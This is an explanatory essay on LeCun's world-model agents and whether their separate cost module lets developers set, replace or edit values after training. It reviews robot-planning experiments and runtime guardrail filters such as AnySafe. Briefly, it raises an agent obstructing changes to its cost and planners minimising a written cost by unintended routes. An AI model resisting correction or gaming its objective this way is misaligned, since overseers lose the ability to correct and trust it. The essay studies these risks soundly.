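# Separate cost modules in world-model AI and whether the choice of values can be left until last

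## The architecture and the claim that values can be added last

The computer scientist Yann LeCun uses the term "objective-driven AI" for systems that choose their actions by planning. Such a system uses a learned model of its surroundings to predict the results of different courses of action, then takes the one whose predicted results best meet explicit objectives. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. He describes the design most fully in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper he wrote while at Meta and New York University.

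The design keeps knowledge and goals in separate modules. The world model predicts what will happen. The cost module gives each predicted situation a number, and a planner looks for actions that make the number small. On the diagram, at least, an engineer could replace the cost module without touching the world model. This suggests that engineers could train the world model now and choose, replace or correct the values later, when people know more about what they want from the machine or have found out what was wrong with their first attempt. That would be very convenient, but whether the design allows it depends on the details of its parts.

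### World models, latent states and planning

LeCun uses the term "world model" more narrowly than others do, for a model that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between LeCun and a Google executive, reduces this to a triple of state, action and next state. CNIL's *From language models to world models*, an explainer from the French data-protection authority, describes LeCun's version as covering possible future states of the world as well as its current state.

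The "state" here is a vector of learned features, called the latent state, that is much shorter than the raw sensor data. A camera delivers millions of numbers per frame, and most of them have no bearing on anything the machine will do. A neural network called an encoder turns the sensor data into the latent state, and the world model makes all its predictions in terms of that vector. LeCun takes this approach because nobody can forecast most of what a camera records, such as the texture of a carpet, leaves moving in the wind or ripples on a pond. He compares the latent state to the quantities in the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature and leaves out the position and velocity of every molecule.

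His proposal for learning such a model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Training starts from pairs of observations x and y, for instance a video clip and the clip that follows it. One encoder turns x into a latent state s_x, another turns y into s_y, and a predictor computes an estimate of s_y from s_x. A further input, z, stands for whatever x leaves open about the future. In LeCun's example a car approaches a fork in the road, and z records whether it goes left or right. The training error is a distance D between the predicted and the actual latent state:

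E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

Encoders that ignore their input and always produce the same vector reduce this error to zero without learning anything, a failure researchers call collapse. So LeCun asks for four things at once: s_x should carry as much information as possible about x, s_y should carry as much as possible about y, s_y should be easy to predict from s_x, and z should carry as little information as possible, since otherwise the predictor could copy the answer from it. For planning, the predictor also takes an action as input.

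This training requires no labels, rewards or instructions, and the hope of choosing values late rests largely on that fact. LeCun observes that if a system learns mainly by predicting what it observes, most of its parameters come from prediction and reward plays "a relatively minor role". However, encoders trained this way keep what helps prediction and drop much of the rest, so a cost written afterwards can depend only on what they kept.

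Once there is a world model, planning becomes a search over possible actions. Control engineers have worked this way since the 1950s and call the method model-predictive control. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step or the first few, observes what happened and plans again from there. Frequent replanning limits the damage from bad forecasts because the controller revises the later steps before carrying them out. LeCun says his planner is an instance of the same method. In his version, the machine learns the world model from data and also learns part of the cost.

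### Six modules and one planning episode

LeCun divides the agent into six modules. Perception uses the encoder to estimate the current state of the world. The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts future states. The cost module turns any state, actual or predicted, into a single number. LeCun calls this number energy and explains it as the agent's "discomfort". A short-term memory stores states together with their costs. The actor proposes sequences of actions and sends the best one to the motors. The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand, including the weights on the different terms of the cost. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

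To follow one episode, suppose that the agent is a robot arm which has to carry a mug to a sink, and that somebody's hand is resting on the table in between. LeCun calls the deliberate way of acting Mode 2. It runs like this:

1. The encoder turns the camera image x into a latent state, s[0] = Enc(x).
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on up to a[T].
3. The world model predicts the resulting states one after another, each from the one before: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
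4. The cost module scores every predicted state, and the sum of the scores, F = C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T]), is the cost of the whole sequence.
5. The actor changes the sequence so as to lower F and goes back to the prediction step, until it has converged on a sequence with a low cost.
6. The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors, and the episode starts over with a new image.

The improvement step can be quite efficient because every module is differentiable. The actor can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost, then adjust all the actions together to lower it. Where actions are discrete or the cost changes abruptly, LeCun instead proposes search methods such as Monte-Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore moves. After each action, the memory stores the states and their costs for later training.

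The loop is the same whatever the cost module computes. With a cost that is low when the mug is on a shelf, the same encoder, world model and actor should put it there.

Planning of this kind is slow, and the agent has a single world model that can serve only one task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a policy module, another neural network, which is trained on the planner's solutions until it can output the same actions directly. The agent can then act in what he calls Mode 1, going straight from perception to action without using the world model or the cost to choose what to do. So the separation shown in the diagram holds only for planned behaviour. A policy module trained under one cost will keep producing actions suited to that cost after an engineer has replaced it with another.

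### What the cost module contains

LeCun writes the cost of a state s as the sum of two parts, each of which is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which is hard-wired and does not learn. TC is the critic, which is trained to predict future intrinsic cost. The configurator sets the weights u and v, and can change them to shift the agent's focus from one subgoal to another.

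In LeCun's account, the intrinsic cost defines the agent's basic nature, and he suggests many different terms for it. For a robot, he suggests counterparts of pain and hunger, which rise with excessive force on the body, with dangerous heat, chemicals or voltages, with heavy power consumption and with a low battery. A legged robot might also have a term that rewards standing up and walking. He includes curiosity and a drive to have a visible effect on the world. His social drives include seeking human company, enjoying praise, and an aversion to people being in pain, which he likens to empathy. He also suggests a high cost for wielding dangerous tools.

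Some of these items are harder to build than others. A voltmeter can measure the battery's voltage, but no instrument measures a bystander's joy or pain, so a term for empathy has to rely on whatever the latent state represents about other people. Critics of the proposal have concentrated on the prosocial terms. LeCun describes what such terms should respond to but leaves open how to compute them.

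The agent needs a critic because it can plan only a limited time ahead. If the arm plans two seconds ahead and a poor grip on the mug leads to a spill after five, the intrinsic cost of every predicted state is low. A critic trained on earlier spills can give the poor grip a high cost immediately. The training data come from the memory, which supplies a past state and the intrinsic cost incurred a time δ later. Training reduces the squared difference between that cost and the critic's forecast, ‖IC(s at time τ+δ) − TC(s at time τ)‖². Designers therefore cannot train the critic until the intrinsic cost exists, and if they later change the intrinsic cost, the critic will still forecast the old one.

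The weights on the cost terms matter as much as the terms themselves. Suppose that in the mug example the cost counts closeness to the hand and energy use, each with a weight of 1. The straight path to the sink scores 4 for closeness and 1 for energy, a total of 5. A detour scores 0 for closeness and 2 for energy, so the arm takes the detour. If the configurator lowers the weight on closeness to 0.1, the straight path's total falls to 1.4 while the detour's stays at 2, and the arm goes past the hand. The world model's predictions and the cost terms are the same in both cases. LeCun sees a similar risk. He prefers simple reweighting for the intrinsic cost because more complex modulation could make the agent's drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". In the example, though, simple reweighting was enough to send the arm past the hand.

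LeCun lists three alternatives to writing an objective. A designer can program each behaviour explicitly, train the agent to copy an expert's actions, or have it infer from those actions what the expert seems to be optimising. LeCun favours a written objective over explicit programming because it takes less engineering and handles surprises better. The designer specifies the outcome and the planner works out how to reach it, including in conditions the designer never considered, but that freedom also makes a badly written objective dangerous.

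### Guardrails, and safety "by design"

In later lectures LeCun gave the cost module a plainer form. The diagrams in LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides of a lecture at Harvard in March of that year, still include the intrinsic cost and the critic, but most of the argument runs on a different pair. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail objectives are immutable terms that, in his words, "ensure safety". The task objective looks at the end of the plan, while the guardrails apply to every state on the way there. Written out, the planner minimises

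Task(s[T]) + the sum of Guardrail(s[t]) over all steps t

The robot arm's task is to get the mug into the sink, and keeping clear of the hand is a guardrail. Scoring only the final state would not distinguish a route that keeps clear of the hand from one that doesn't, since the mug ends up in the sink either way.

A hierarchy of such planners handles long tasks. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level works with coarse states and minimises the distance to Paris. Its plan produces a subtask for the level below, which is to minimise the distance to the airport. Lower levels handle going out to the street and finding a taxi. Guardrails apply at each level. A designer would write the task objective at the top and the system would generate the objectives beneath it, so no human would have written most of the goals an agent pursues at any moment.

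The lecture and the 2022 paper share a diagram but describe quite different systems. The paper describes something like an animal, with competing drives and a configurator that shifts the balance between them, while the lecture describes a tool with a task and guardrails. Both the task and the guardrails are part of the tool's values, but only the task can change with each assignment. The changeable task suits somebody who wants to leave the choice of values open, but the fixed guardrails are awkward for that purpose.

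LeCun makes the safety claim about the later version of the architecture. On one slide, he calls for systems that are "controllable & safe" and adds "By design, not by fine-tuning." Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes part of a talk he gave in Paris while still at Meta, in which he used almost the same words and added that large language models rely on fine-tuning. The reasoning seems to be that a planner can only output what minimises its objectives, so safety comes from a calculation made before each action and does not depend on whether the training examples covered the situation. This is a real difference from fine-tuning, but safety still depends on the guardrail terms measuring the right thing and on the world model correctly predicting what they will measure.

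The argument for a separate cost module contrasts it throughout with large language models. A language model learns from text to predict the next token, roughly the next word, and its developers then train it further to behave well. LeCun and Manyika describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback: the model produces many answers, people rate them, and training adjusts the parameters so that good answers score higher and bad ones lower. The same parameters also hold what the model knows about chemistry or French grammar. No component contains only the values, so a developer who wants different values has to train the model again and check what else has changed. In 2022 LeCun went further and wrote that specifying a goal dynamically in such models was "essentially impossible". That was too strong, since anyone who types an instruction into a chatbot gives it a goal on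 the spot. He was right in a narrower sense, because the network processes the instruction as more text, and training determines how it weighs that text against everything else.

LeCun also gave his Harvard audience a numerical argument that language models cannot be controlled. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 500 tokens, this is about 0.7 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that errors are equally likely at every token and that no later token can repair an earlier one. The second assumption fails for a model that checks its work. A planner that feeds each predicted state into the next prediction also accumulates errors, which it can correct by replanning, so the argument does little to show that one design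 is safer than the other.

LeCun has since taken the programme to his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), where he is executive chairman. Smith (2025) reported that, less than a month after announcing his departure from Meta, LeCun was in talks to raise money for the company at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. AMI Labs says on its website that its systems will understand the real world, have persistent memory, be able to reason and plan, and be "controllable and safe". It says world models will let them plan sequences of actions for a task "subject to safety guardrails". The company aims to work in industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare, where a wrong action can hurt somebody.

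In optimisation, "subject to" introduces a constraint that every acceptable plan has to meet, however much breaking it would gain. In LeCun's lecture, the planner instead minimises a sum in which violating a guardrail adds a penalty, and a large enough improvement on the task can outweigh that penalty. The phrase comes from a company website and may be loose, but the two versions would behave differently in exactly the cases for which people want guardrails.

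LeCun has remained confident in 2026. In a lecture at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September, he rejected a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow the development of frontier models, and again presented JEPA as the better route to machines that understand the world (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). Two weeks later he gave an interview to Fortune (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Neither the lecture nor the interview is evidence about the architecture. AMI Labs presents controllability as a goal, and its public statement of aims includes no test of it.

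### From controllability to deferred values

LeCun claims that people can control such a system by giving it a task and guardrails, and that its actions will serve the task and respect the guardrails. He does not claim that developers can train the world model first and choose the guardrails afterwards. That further claim is a natural inference from a diagram in which the cost is a separate box, and it covers at least three different things that a developer might want to do.

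Postponing means writing the first cost after training the world model. A laboratory might train on video for two years and only then decide what goals the machine should have. Replacing means giving the same world model a different cost between runs, as when a factory moves its robot from packing to cleaning, or swaps a guardrail that turned out to be badly written for a better one. Editing means changing an agent's cost while it is running and partway through a plan.

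For values to be deferrable in all three ways, six things have to be true.

1. A trained world model follows a new cost. More exactly, a planner that uses the model can find good actions for a cost that had no part in the model's training. LeCun treats something close to this as "a reasonable hypothesis", namely that one world model could serve a range of tasks in its environment "with minor changes".
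2. Little else needs retraining. The critic and the policy modules both learn from a particular cost, so both are out of date when the cost changes. How much that matters depends on how much of the agent's behaviour runs through them.
3. Engineers can train the world model before they know its purpose. Prediction needs no reward, which speaks for this. On the other side, LeCun says that which aspects of the world are relevant depends on the task, and he puts curiosity among the intrinsic costs partly so that the agent will meet a wider range of situations to learn from. In his own design, then, some of the cost is already at work while the world model is learning.
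4. Designers can write the values they intend over the latent states. The cost module receives nothing else. If the encoder has dropped the features that distinguish a sleeping person from an injured one, no cost can treat the two differently.
5. Minimising the written cost produces the intended behaviour. A planner searches for whatever makes the number small, and it may find sequences of actions that do so by a route the designer would have ruled out, or that look good only because the world model is wrong about them.
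6. Designers can still change the cost when they want to. That requires access to the cost module and an agent that does not obstruct the change, and LeCun's own rule that the intrinsic cost be immutable, even to outsiders, sits badly with it.

The first five concern what a cost can do once it is installed, while the last concerns whether anyone can still access it. The last could fail even in a system where the other five hold.

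The three kinds of deferral do not need all six equally. A developer who only postpones the cost has no old critic or policy to retrain, because neither could have existed before the cost did, but he depends heavily on having trained the world model well for a purpose he did not yet know. Replacing the cost can work where postponing it would not. A world model built for driving might accept many different driving costs, cautious or hurried, and still be useless for nursing. Its developers could change their minds about how the car should drive, but they had chosen driving early on. Editing is the most demanding, because the agent is still choosing its actions under the old cost when someone tries to install the new one.

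## Giving a trained world model a new objective

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross an office, and its world model predicts the outcomes of two routes. Route A takes 10 seconds and passes close to one person. Route B takes 14 seconds and passes nobody. If the cost is the time in seconds, the planner picks A because its cost is lower. An engineer then adds 6 to the cost for every close pass. This raises A's cost to 16, while B's stays at 14, so the planner picks B. The engineer has changed only how the planner calculates cost, so the world model's weights and its two predictions are the same as before.

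Any penalty above 4 would have had this effect, because B takes 4 seconds longer. So the engineer can decide long after training how many extra seconds it is worth taking to keep away from people, and can change that number later.

The example assumes that the world model predicts both travel time and distance to people, and predicts them correctly for whichever route the new cost favours. An engineer who writes a model by hand can include both quantities. A learned model provides only a vector of features, and it may predict badly in situations that were rare in its training data. An engineer can always compute a new cost from the predicted states, but the planner may still fail to find good actions for it. Researchers have been testing new costs on learned models, mostly in small simulations and sometimes on real robot arms.

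### Goals given as pictures

Most of these experiments avoid writing a cost by hand. Instead, somebody gives the system a picture of the situation they want. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state z_g, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result ẑ lies close to it. *AdaJEPA* (2026), a paper on planning with JEPA models, gives the typical measure as the squared distance between the two:

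d(ẑ, z_g) = ‖ẑ − z_g‖²

Each new picture of a goal defines a new cost function, so changing the task takes about as long as taking a photograph. DINO-WM, which Gaoyue Zhou, LeCun and two colleagues published in 2024, was an early system of this kind. They kept an existing image encoder, DINOv2, unchanged and trained only the part that predicts how actions change the encoder's features.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tried the method on real robot arms. They first trained an encoder of up to 1 billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video by having the network predict the latent features of hidden parts of each clip. Then they froze the encoder and trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a human-controlled table-top arm. The recordings included both failed and successful attempts, and the training data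 had no labels for the outcomes or the operator's goals. The predictor's inputs were the images, the gripper's position and opening, and the changes in that position and opening between frames, which served as the actions. The resulting world model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

To choose a move, the planner draws 800 candidate actions at random, keeps those with the lowest predicted distance to the goal picture, draws new candidates around them and repeats this ten times. The arm carries out one move of at most about 13 centimetres, the camera takes another image, and the search starts again. Each move takes 16 seconds to plan.

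The team ran the same weights on arms in two laboratories, neither of which appears in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. For comparison they used Octo, a network that imitates recorded actions, after training it further on the same robot dataset with goal pictures. These are the average success rates:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
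| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Reach while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Reach while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The arm succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it in the separate grasping test, which is odd. With only twenty trials per task, chance may explain some of the difference. The extra help the arm received in the pick-and-place tasks may also explain some of it.

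That help consisted of three pictures instead of one, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner worked towards the first picture for 4 time steps, the second for 10 and the third for the last 4. The system thus changed its cost twice during a job while the world model stayed the same, which is a small example of what choosing values late requires. However, a person had chosen the pictures and the timetable. A planner that looks one move ahead needs them because the way to the final picture often leads through scenes that resemble it less. For example, the arm has to fetch the cup before it can bring it anywhere. Looking further ahead would help in principle, but prediction errors build up with every step and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

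The same cost worked much worse with another world model. Assran and colleagues also minimised the distance to the goal picture when planning with Cosmos, a video generator they had adapted to the same robot data. In the one laboratory where they compared the two models, the arm still reached positions in 80 per cent of trials with Cosmos, but it never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task. Cosmos took 4 minutes to plan each move, even with a tenth as many candidate actions as V-JEPA 2-AC, so the smaller search may explain part of the difference. V-JEPA 2-AC had weaknesses too. It had to infer from the image which way the arm would move, and the team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that suited all the experiments.

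Such models can be quite small. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained one with 15 million parameters on a single graphics processor in a few hours, using recorded images and actions with no rewards or task descriptions. They tested it on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into position, moving a cube with a robot arm, steering a two-jointed arm and navigating between two rooms. The cost was again the squared distance to the latent state of a goal picture. On the block task, the model's success rate was 18 per cent higher than an earlier JEPA planner's. DINO-WM did slightly better on the cube task, and both older systems did better on the two-room task, the simplest of the four. Computing a complete plan took less than a second. The limitations Maes and colleagues name include short planning horizons and the need for recordings that cover the environment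 well.

None of these systems uses a reward while its world model is learning, and that seems to matter. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, say that the neural world models in state-of-the-art model-based reinforcement learning are generally tied to the task they were trained on. Models in that field usually learn to predict rewards along with observations, so the reward influences which features they keep. The researchers instead make the predicted reward depend only on a set of structured symbols within the latent state, so that new reward functions over the same symbols work without further experience. A designer using this method can choose the reward later but has to choose the symbols beforehand. LeCun's reward-free training removes one reason why a model might not work with a new cost, but it does not ensure that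 the model will have the features the new cost needs.

### Reversing the objective

Swapping one goal picture for another is a modest change because the agent still has to approach something. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the agent move away from something instead. Their agent is a dot in a 64-by-64-pixel picture of two rooms with a door between them. They trained a JEPA world model on 3 million recorded steps of dots wandering about, with no rewards. To reach a goal, the planner minimises the distance between the predicted latent states and the goal's latent state, summed over the steps of the plan.

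Then they let another dot chase the agent by the shortest path. Without retraining anything, they replaced the goal in the cost with the chaser's position and reversed the sign, so the planner now tried to maximize the distance. An episode counted as a success if the agent stayed at least 1.4 pixels away from the chaser for 100 steps, and the team varied the chaser's speed to change the difficulty.

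Four of the five rival methods in the study could not attempt this task because they had learned policies that can only go to a given goal, not stay away from one. The fifth, HILP, learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states, plus a policy that can move in any direction through that space. Sobal and colleagues reversed the direction to make HILP flee. The planner evaded the chaser more successfully than HILP and was farther from it by the end.

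This clearly demonstrates that the cost is a separate part, although the new cost uses the same ingredient as the old one.

Both costs measure how far apart two dots are, and the first includes every feature the second needs. The setting is also tiny, and Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that the findings may not carry over to physical robots.

The planner was more flexible than the rival methods but did worse on the ordinary task. With good training data, it reached its goals in 80 per cent of episodes, compared with 86 to 100 per cent for the rival methods, and it took about 100 times as long as a trained policy to compute an episode. Its success also depended on where the dots had been in the recordings. When the team removed every recording in which a dot went through the door, the planner's success rate at reaching the other room fell to 34 per cent. A new cost can send the agent to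 places that the recordings hardly cover, where the planner's predictions are poor.

### One cube instead of three

Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPlanner*, changed the objective in a way closer to everyday instructions. A person steered a robot arm for about four hours, pushing things around on a table without any particular aim. The team used these recordings to train a world model that predicts camera images and a second network that proposes actions like the person's. The planner uses Monte-Carlo tree search to explore sequences of these actions. Sticking to familiar actions also keeps the planner in situations where the world model's predictions are fairly reliable.

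In one experiment with three cubes on a table, an image-recognition program cuts out the objects of interest, and the reward depends on how closely these match the same objects in a goal picture. The planner moves all three cubes into place when all are selected, and moves a single cube when only that one is selected. The paper shows this with example plans but gives no success rate. Because the reward does not depend on where the unselected cubes end up, the planner may push them around if this helps to move the selected one. Keeping them undisturbed would require another term in the reward.

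The team measured how often the planner succeeded in pushing a T-shaped block to the centre of the board, using two rewards. One reward used a tracker to measure how far the block was from its target position and angle. The other came from a network that had learned to recognise progress from videos of people doing the task. A trial counted as a success if at any point the block came within 2.5 centimetres of the target at roughly the right angle. The planner succeeded in 52 per cent of trials with the tracker-based reward and 69 per cent with the learned reward. The better of two networks trained to imitate demonstrations succeeded in 49 per cent. With a tolerance of 10 centimetres, the figures were 91, 97 and 88 per cent.

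The team measured these percentages in the learned world model, which they used as a simulator so that every method could start from the same 100 positions. The results show that the planner can find actions the model predicts will work, but the planner has an obvious advantage because it is tested in the same model it plans with. The team also ran plans for the block on the real arm, but showed only three examples.

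Both rewards describe the same goal, but the measured distance gives no credit for intermediate moves, such as going round the block to push it from the other side. The learned reward does credit them and was the better of the two, but it needed videos of the task. So only the world model could be trained without knowing the task in advance.

### When distance is a poor guide

A similar problem arises when the goal is given as a picture. If a dot is directly across a wall from its goal, the current picture and the goal picture look almost the same, even though the dot has a long way to go. A planner that minimises the difference between them may leave the dot pressed against the wall. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) keeps an image encoder and a world model fixed and trains only a small extra network, which adjusts the latent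 states so that distance reflects progress towards the goal. The network learns from recorded trajectories, without an expert's targets. In two environments, with 50 test cases each, success rose from 54 to 98 per cent and from 82 to 96 per cent.

This is good news for anyone who wants to change objectives late, because the world model was evidently good enough and the fault lay in the cost. It also means that a failure with a new cost does not show that the world model lacks the necessary knowledge. Another way to get a better distance is less helpful for late changes. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) call the planning ability of JEPA models limited and improve it by training the encoder so that the distance between two states in the latent space approximates the cost of getting from one to the other. Planning improved significantly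 on simple control tasks. However, the world model is then built on the assumption that the agent will be asked to reach particular states, and planning with a later cost of another kind may not benefit or may get worse.

### Changing a guardrail at run time

For safety, being able to replace a constraint matters more than being able to replace a goal. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test so far. It describes a robot system that lets a user show the robot a picture of what must not happen. In the main example, a robot arm sweeps small objects across a table with a brush. One user wants a certain region of the table kept clear, while the next wants the objects swept into that region and a different region kept clear.

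The system is a safety filter, which checks actions that something else has proposed. It uses a number V(z; z_c), where z is the current latent state and z_c is the latent state of the forbidden picture. V estimates how far the robot can stay from the forbidden situation if it does its best to avoid it from now on. For each proposed action, the world model predicts the next state. If V for that state is above a threshold δ, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it carries out an evasive action from a second network. Because the filter is a constraint, unlike the penalty in the delivery example, no gain on the task can override it.

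Agrawal and colleagues prepared the filter for pictures it would get later by training it on the world model's predictions, with forbidden pictures drawn at random from the world model's training data. They found that raw distance in the latent space was a poor measure of danger, so they used labelled examples to train another small network to tell when two pictures show objects in similar positions.

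In simulation, the team used a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. It started from 250 positions from which it was possible to stay safe, and it stayed safe from 231 of them (92.4 per cent). A filter trained for a single forbidden region managed 90.8 per cent, so making the guardrail changeable did not noticeably reduce safety. Without the network trained on labels, the figure fell to 83.6 per cent, and the share of unsafe states that the filter classed as safe rose from 8 to 48 per cent. On the real arm, a person steered the brush while the filter monitored it. The team recorded 30 sweeps towards various forbidden regions and replayed them with the filter switched on. It succeeded more often than a set of three filters with fixed regions. In a further test, the forbidden region lay between two of the fixed ones, and only the changeable filter detected the danger.

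The user can also make the same guardrail stricter by changing δ, which requires some labelled examples but no retraining of the filter. In the simulation, raising the required distance from 0.3 to 0.5 metres increased the average closest approach from 0.38 to 0.57 metres. The team chose δ with a statistical method that guarantees a minimum rate of detecting forbidden states. This guarantee covers the measure of similarity but not the trained estimate of whether the robot can still escape, so it does not rule out failures like the 19 in 250 starts.

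AnySafe can replace a safety constraint while the robot is running, but only with a kind its designers prepared for. The filter was trained on thousands of forbidden images, and the labels defined images as similar when their objects were in similar places. Agrawal and colleagues say that it adapts only to images seen during the training of the world model. A user who wanted to forbid pushing too hard would need new labels, and perhaps new sensors.

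### From pictures to honesty and care

Pictures are an awkward way to state goals, and recent work has begun to replace them with words. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing network that places videos and written descriptions in a common space. Its world model predicts the network's features for future video, and the cost is low when these are close to the features of the written task. Training the world model required only video and actions. In one simulation, the system solved 87 per cent of 288 tasks with unfamiliar instructions, compared with an average of 22 per cent for ten models trained to turn images and instructions directly into actions. Users can specify a new cost by typing a description of the task, which considerably widens the range of possible costs.

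The formula would also return a number for "be honest" or "take good care of the patient", but it is doubtful that the number for "be honest" would measure honesty. Li and colleagues tested instructions whose success is visible in the scene. On video, a robot receptionist telling a visitor the truth can look exactly like one lying to him. Honesty depends on how the receptionist's words relate to the facts and to what it has reason to believe. A cost for honesty would need a latent state that represents these things, and none of the experiments included an attempt to build one.

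Care is also hard to judge over short periods, because it may take weeks to become clear whether a patient has been looked after well. A resting patient and one who has had too strong a sedative may look equally peaceful for the next minute. V-JEPA 2-AC planned one move ahead, and the longest plans in WorldPlanner covered about a minute. LeCun's critic is supposed to account for delayed effects by forecasting later costs, but these goal-picture planners had no critic, so they provide little evidence about whether it could.

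These tests also differ from the architecture that LeCun presents as safe. In his lecture, a single planner minimises a task objective together with guardrails. The goal-picture experiments have a task but no guardrail, and on AnySafe's real arm a person supplied the task by steering the brush. None of these studies kept a planner's task the same, changed its guardrail and checked whether the planner found another good way to do the job, as the delivery robot does in the example.

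There is fairly strong evidence that one world model can serve several objectives when a camera can check the goal within seconds, although the robot arms still drop things. A warehouse could reasonably train its model first and decide later which shelf the boxes go on. A hospital that hoped to add care for patients in the same way would be assuming that what works for moving boxes also works for treating people, which the experiments have not yet tested.

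## What has to be retrained when the objective changes

The planners that worked from goal images could switch tasks at once partly because they had little else to update, only an encoder, a world model and a search procedure. LeCun's full design adds a critic, policy modules and a configurator, which would all still reflect the old cost after an engineer replaced it.

### Parts that keep the old cost

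The critic in LeCun's design learns from the agent's records of past states and their intrinsic costs, so replacing the cost makes both the critic and its training data out of date. Further training on the same records would only reinforce the critic's old forecasts. The records are fairly easy to repair because they include the states, so the engineer can run the new cost on each state and overwrite the old number.

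A critic retrained on the corrected records can still be wrong, because the records show what happened while the agent was following the old cost. Suppose a robot used to hurry through a busy corridor and brushed past people on most trips. The retrained critic will give that corridor a high cost, although a robot following the new cost might wait at the entrance until the way was clear. The critic must therefore also be trained on new experience gathered under the new cost, either in the real world or in the world model's predictions.

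The policy modules have the same problem because they learn by copying the planner's solutions (distillation). LeCun's agent may have several policy modules, each for a particular set of tasks, and a change to one widely used cost term could put all of them out of date. Outdated modules can still influence the agent when it switches to deliberate planning, because LeCun also suggests using a policy module's output as the planner's first draft. A planner that improves this draft in small steps may never reach a quite different plan if all the plans in between are worse.

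The configurator would have learned which weights and subgoals lead to a low intrinsic cost under the old cost module, whatever the training method. LeCun also says that the gradient of the cost can pass back through the world model and the perception module for learning as well as for planning. If engineers used that option, the old cost would help shape the encoder and the world model, and replacing the cost module would not remove all of its influence.

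LeCun's intrinsic cost is immutable, so his critic never has to be retrained for a new one. Retraining is a problem for people who want to use the architecture so they can change the objective later. Even those who only postpone writing the cost still have to train a critic and policies once they have written it.

### A critic that counts only seconds

The delivery robot example shows how an outdated critic can keep a correct new cost from taking effect. The old cost counted only seconds, and it was 10 for route A and 14 for route B. The new penalty for passing close to a person raises A's cost to 16.

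Suppose the planner looks one second ahead and relies on the critic for the rest of the trip. The robot meets nobody in the first second of either route. The critic learned from time alone, so it forecasts a further 9 for A and 13 for B. The totals are 10 and 14, so the robot sets off along A, as it did before the change.

The new cost takes effect when the person comes within the planner's one-second view, but by then it is too late. Suppose the person is halfway along the route and the robot has been driving for 4 seconds. Going on will take 6 more seconds and incur the penalty of 6, for a total of 12. Turning back will take 4 seconds, and route B another 14, for a total of 18. Even a planner with perfect forecasts would now drive past the person. An engineer who tested the cost module by itself would find nothing wrong, because it assigns the right penalty to every close pass.

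Planning all the way to the end avoids this, because the planner adds up the new cost over every predicted state and needs no forecast of what comes afterwards. For two known routes and one prediction per second, this takes only 24 predictions. But a robot that can choose among four moves every second has 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, possible 14-second sequences. Good search methods examine a tiny fraction of these but still need more computation as plans get longer.

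Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, used a standard planning method, MPPI, to control a simulated human body. An "oracle" version of the planner took at least 30 minutes to produce 300 steps, which is ten seconds of movement. The ordinary version, which used a learned model, performed poorly on every kind of task.

A slow robot on wheels could tolerate some of this. After changing the cost, its engineers could switch off the critic and the policy modules and let the planner work alone until they had trained replacements. A walking robot could not rely on the planner alone, because it would fall over before the planner finished calculating.

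### Storing consequences instead of costs

The robot's critic cannot adapt because it stores only a total. If it had forecast the seconds and the close passes separately, the engineer could have applied the new penalty to the old forecasts. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into a general method in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning trains agents to collect as much reward as possible, and a cost is a reward with the sign reversed.

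Barreto and colleagues describe each step by a vector of features φ and assume that the reward for the step is a weighted sum of them, r = φ·w. For any way of behaving π, called a policy, the successor features ψ are the features the agent can expect to accumulate if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The value of the action is then

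Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

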